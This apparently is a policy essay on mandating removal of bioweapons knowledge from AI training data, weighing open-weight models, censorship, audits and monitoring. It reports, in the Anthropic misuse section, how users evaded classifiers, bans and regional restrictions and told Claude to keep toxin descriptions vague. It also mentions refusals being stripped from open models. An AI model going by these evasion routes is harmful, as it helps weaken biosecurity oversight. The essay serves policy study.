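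There may still be time for the science to improve. Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on AI and biological weapons from the research organisation RAND, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). But an open-weight model released while lawmakers wait will still be available when people have better tools for retraining it. MacCarthy also rejects the idea that safeguards are pointless because people can remove them. That is a good argument for requiring precautions, which can be worth taking even if they sometimes fail, but a weaker one for requiring proof, because the science limits what developers can prove.

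A method written into law could soon be out of date. Companies that make synthetic DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that "static lists are insufficient" once people can easily design new organisms. A legally required blocklist for training data could become outdated in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that AI agents may help users restore abilities that a developer filtered out. Lawmakers could instead specify the result they want, or let an expert body revise the details.

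Broad filtering can also hold back medicine and chemistry, which was Jerry Wei's main reason for doubting that Anthropic should do it. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse the right biology questions, describes a similar problem with safeguards that block whole categories of biology. Guerra proposes giving legitimate scientists access to the most sensitive datasets through a tiered system. This would preserve much of the research, but not for scientists who have trouble getting approved, such as those at small institutions or in countries that the people running the system distrust.

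Requiring proof of absence may also reward paperwork if regulators can't check the claims, because a company that only files a confident statement looks the same as one that did the work. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, describe a similar problem in AI research. Many leading conferences ask authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, but an analysis of statements from 2020 found that most authors did so superficially. One conference supplies a stock sentence for papers whose implications are well known. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking only for evidence an auditor can check, such as signed training records and the results of a retraining test, and by punishing false statements.

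Stout (2026) raises a different objection in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, that a ban on open-weight models would protect a few large US companies from competition. Stout thinks the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to stop misuse, because they can observe accounts, payments and patterns of use. That argument is about hacking and the copying of models, and companies can't observe someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. The worry about competition is more relevant to a rule requiring filtering. A small company could probably afford a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but expert testing could cost much more.

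R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". For biological weapons, making help harder to get could be worthwhile because many of the people governments worry about lack the skill to find it another way, though it would do much less to stop a state laboratory.

### Censorship and who decides

A developer can use the same filter that removes weapons knowledge from training data to remove any other subject. Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods for making models safe are also tools for censorship, and that the outcome depends on who chooses the targets. Filtering training data takes more computing and expertise than adding instructions or output filters later, but they think it changes the model most fundamentally.

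Ball and Hackemann's main example is China. Citing a 2024 *Financial Times* article, they describe how Chinese AI companies remove politically sensitive material from training data and build lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's official newspaper has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text for training. Studies they cite found that Western models also give censored answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because much of the text available in it reflects state censorship. Whoever controls data at its source can therefore influence models whose developers never agreed to it.

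The features that make filtering useful for keeping weapons knowledge out of a model would also make it useful for censorship. Ball and Hackemann describe, without endorsing it, a libertarian view that ways around a model's refusals are a kind of "freedom insurance". A filter that still works when someone gets past the refusals would weaken that insurance. A filter for weapons knowledge also needs a partly secret list of targets, so the public couldn't check that the list covered only weapons knowledge.

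Ball and Hackemann support continued work on safeguards, which they consider necessary to prevent serious harm. They also set out the view that the danger of censorship is exaggerated, since governments can censor by simply banning models, and courts in liberal democracies protect free speech. They think the US Constitution would probably prevent the government from imposing censorship on AI models. That protection could also complicate a filtering mandate. When the NTIA asked for views on open weights, some respondents argued that the First Amendment protects sharing them.

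At present, developers decide what to exclude. A government could decide instead, but officials would then control what models may learn. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a third option for pathogen data, an independent board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. They do not want the scientists' opponents or funders to enforce the rules. Their proposal is partly a reaction to the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide who may use genetic data and have made some decisions that scientists found arbitrary. The board's rules would identify restricted data by objective features, such as virus family and data quantity, to leave little room for personal judgement.

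It would be harder to write such rules for ordinary text, which isn't labelled by virus family. A law could still limit the filter to CBRN weapons and give independent auditors access to the full list. Ball and Hackemann also call for standard tests of what information models suppress. An auditor could test a model on history, politics and ordinary medicine to check whether a filter had removed too much, without publishing the list. Their other remedy, a wide choice of competing models, would help less under a mandate, because every model would have to exclude the same material.

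### Options between the two

Lawmakers could choose from several options between a full mandate and leaving everything to developers, and they could combine them.

| Option | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers report what they removed, how much, and the measured effect | A developer can comply by reporting that it removed nothing |
| Outside audit | Independent experts examine the data, records and model | They could miss small amounts of hidden data |
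| Performance standard | The model stays below a set level of dangerous ability | The result depends on the test |
| Duties for open weights only | Developers meet extra requirements before publishing weights | Closed models can still leak or be copied |
| Two versions of a model | The public gets a filtered version and vetted users get a fuller one | Someone has to vet the users and protect the fuller version |
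| Control at the source | Data holders restrict access to the most hazardous data | Data already in public remain available |

Disclosure would be the easiest to introduce, because several laws already require developers to describe their training data in general terms. Audits would need qualified auditors. Anthropic's framework suggests that the federal government could license evaluators and test for catastrophic risks. The Belfer Center notes that the United States doesn't yet require outside audits nationally, and there is little evidence on how well such audits would work for training data. A more modest first step would be to require every developer of a powerful model to evaluate its biological risks before release. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) notes that no federal rule requires this.

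A performance standard would let developers use filtering, removable modules or something better. It could take the form

S(B) − R ≤ d,

where S(B) is the model's score on a confidential test after someone retrains it with budget B, R is the score of a reference such as a person with a search engine, and d is the largest gap the regulator will accept. Everything depends on those choices. The strongest safeguard in the earlier experiments on medical text, for example, would have withstood retraining on one million tokens but not on three million. A regulator would also have to keep the test questions secret, or developers could train their models to do badly on them.

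*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* proposes measures for open-weight models, most of which would apply only if the government found that the models posed an unacceptable risk. This would avoid burdening developers of harmless models, but someone would first have to evaluate the models well. By contrast, the US government's new voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy.

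*ABC-Bench* supports offering different versions of a model to different users. It suggests withholding the ability to evade DNA screening from everyone and providing tiered access to two other laboratory abilities. GRAM's removable modules could make these versions cheaper to produce than training each one separately.

Experts on biological risk generally treat data removal as one safeguard among several. RAND's report recommends nine measures, including managing information, restricting access to weapons materials and detecting misuse. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) shortlists removing information from models alongside disease surveillance and checks before companies make DNA. If these other measures work, a developer wouldn't have to prove that its model is completely ignorant for the overall risk to be acceptable.

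### An open-weight language model

Filtering matters most for an open-weight language model. Developers could reasonably be required to report the filter's effect and then have independent testers retrain the model before the weights are published. The testers should compare the retrained model with existing open-weight models and with a fixed limit, so that a series of small increases doesn't go unnoticed.

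MacCarthy mentions an open-weight Chinese model that answered a question about how to make a dangerous virus after its refusals were removed. This shows why refusals aren't enough, but MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was correct. A retraining test with expert graders would assess whether the model's answers are correct.

Records of pretraining data would also miss distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a leading one can help someone gain dangerous biological capabilities even when the conversations used to train it contain little biology. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because other companies copy its models, but the finding fits other evidence that models can infer information that is not stated in their training data. An audit would therefore have to cover distillation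 data, and the retraining test would have to use the finished model.

Enforcement would be hardest against foreign developers. MacCarthy thinks the United States could ban models that fail a safety review, because most people download models from platforms or run them on cloud services that US law can reach. MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which can work even though some people break the law. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone who has a model can copy it almost for free. Stout notes that US export rules generally don't cover freely published software, and that the main emergency trade law exempts informational materials. A ban on hosting a dangerous model might keep it from many casual users, but probably not from a determined group.

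### A closed model behind monitoring

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse gives unusual evidence about what monitoring can achieve. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could also help someone develop weapons. In all five, people or services got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

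| Case | Research | What the safety classifier did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application to enhance chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests | Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days |
| 2 | Planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | The researcher got limited help over several weeks |
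| 3 | A grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | Did not block it | Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| 4 | A collection of venom molecules and a program to modify them, mainly to find new drugs | Largely let it through | Anthropic banned the account for evading regional restrictions |
| 5 | Computer-aided redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely let it through | Anthropic banned the accounts for the same reason |

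The first two cases show that a classifier can stop the kinds of requests it was built to recognise. Monitoring also gave Anthropic information that filtering training data would not have. The blocked grant application in the first case named a military research institute, which prompted an investigation. Anthropic then found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies.

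But the platform's operator got around the bans by opening new accounts, and its users kept reaching Claude through services that don't retain conversations. The platform also began sending sensitive requests to more permissive models. Anthropic later saw evidence that the chikungunya research had continued and that Claude had helped edit its written results. Stout is right that the provider could see the misuse before a regulator would have, but the provider still failed to stop it.

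In the third case, the application focused on weakening a virus, which can help in making a vaccine, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus. The fourth and fifth cases involved possible medicines that could also be poisons. In the fifth, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, so it wasn't meant to block this work, and it couldn't reliably detect what the scientists intended. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

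The five cases can't show how often monitoring fails, because Anthropic can report only what it found and chose these cases as illustrations. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse.

A narrow filter on weapons text would probably have made little difference in the last three cases, because the researchers were specialists who used Claude for writing, analysis and design that drew on ordinary biology. A filter broad enough to prevent that help would also have kept Claude from helping people who develop vaccines and painkillers. Mandatory proof of absence is therefore less useful for a closed model than vetted access, retained records and outside checks on the monitoring.

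Filtering could still be useful where monitoring is weak, as the second case suggests. The classifier left the researcher with older models, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. If a company offered two versions of its model, as O'Brien suggested, it could limit customers whose conversations leave no record to the filtered one unless they accepted more oversight. A rule that applied to all providers would also make it harder for users to switch to a more permissive competitor, as the platform in the first case did.

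### A protein model

For a protein model, data exclusion is easy to define and measure. A regulator could require the developer to list the virus families it left out of the training data, and compare the model with one trained on all the data. But a certificate of absence would provide little assurance for an open-weight protein model, because others could easily restore the knowledge from public data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* urges policymakers to consider this weakness.

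A basic safety assessment would be a better first requirement than proof of absence. Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities that developers often release biological models without such an assessment. Many of these developers are academics without a company's budget for testing, so a rule would have to be simple or come with funding. Companies that host their own biological models could also screen users' requests and the models' outputs.

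Controlling data at the source is more promising here than for text, provided the controls cover data that are not yet public. At a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. Bloomfield and colleagues think such controls could make it easier to publish models, since an attacker would lack the data needed to retrain them. They want the rules to cover private companies as well as government-funded scientists, unlike many earlier US policies on dangerous research. They also want Congress to fund a secure computing platform that small laboratories could use.

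If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH issue a first version of the rules for the scientists it funds. That would be quicker but would leave out other countries and much of the private sector. They accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.
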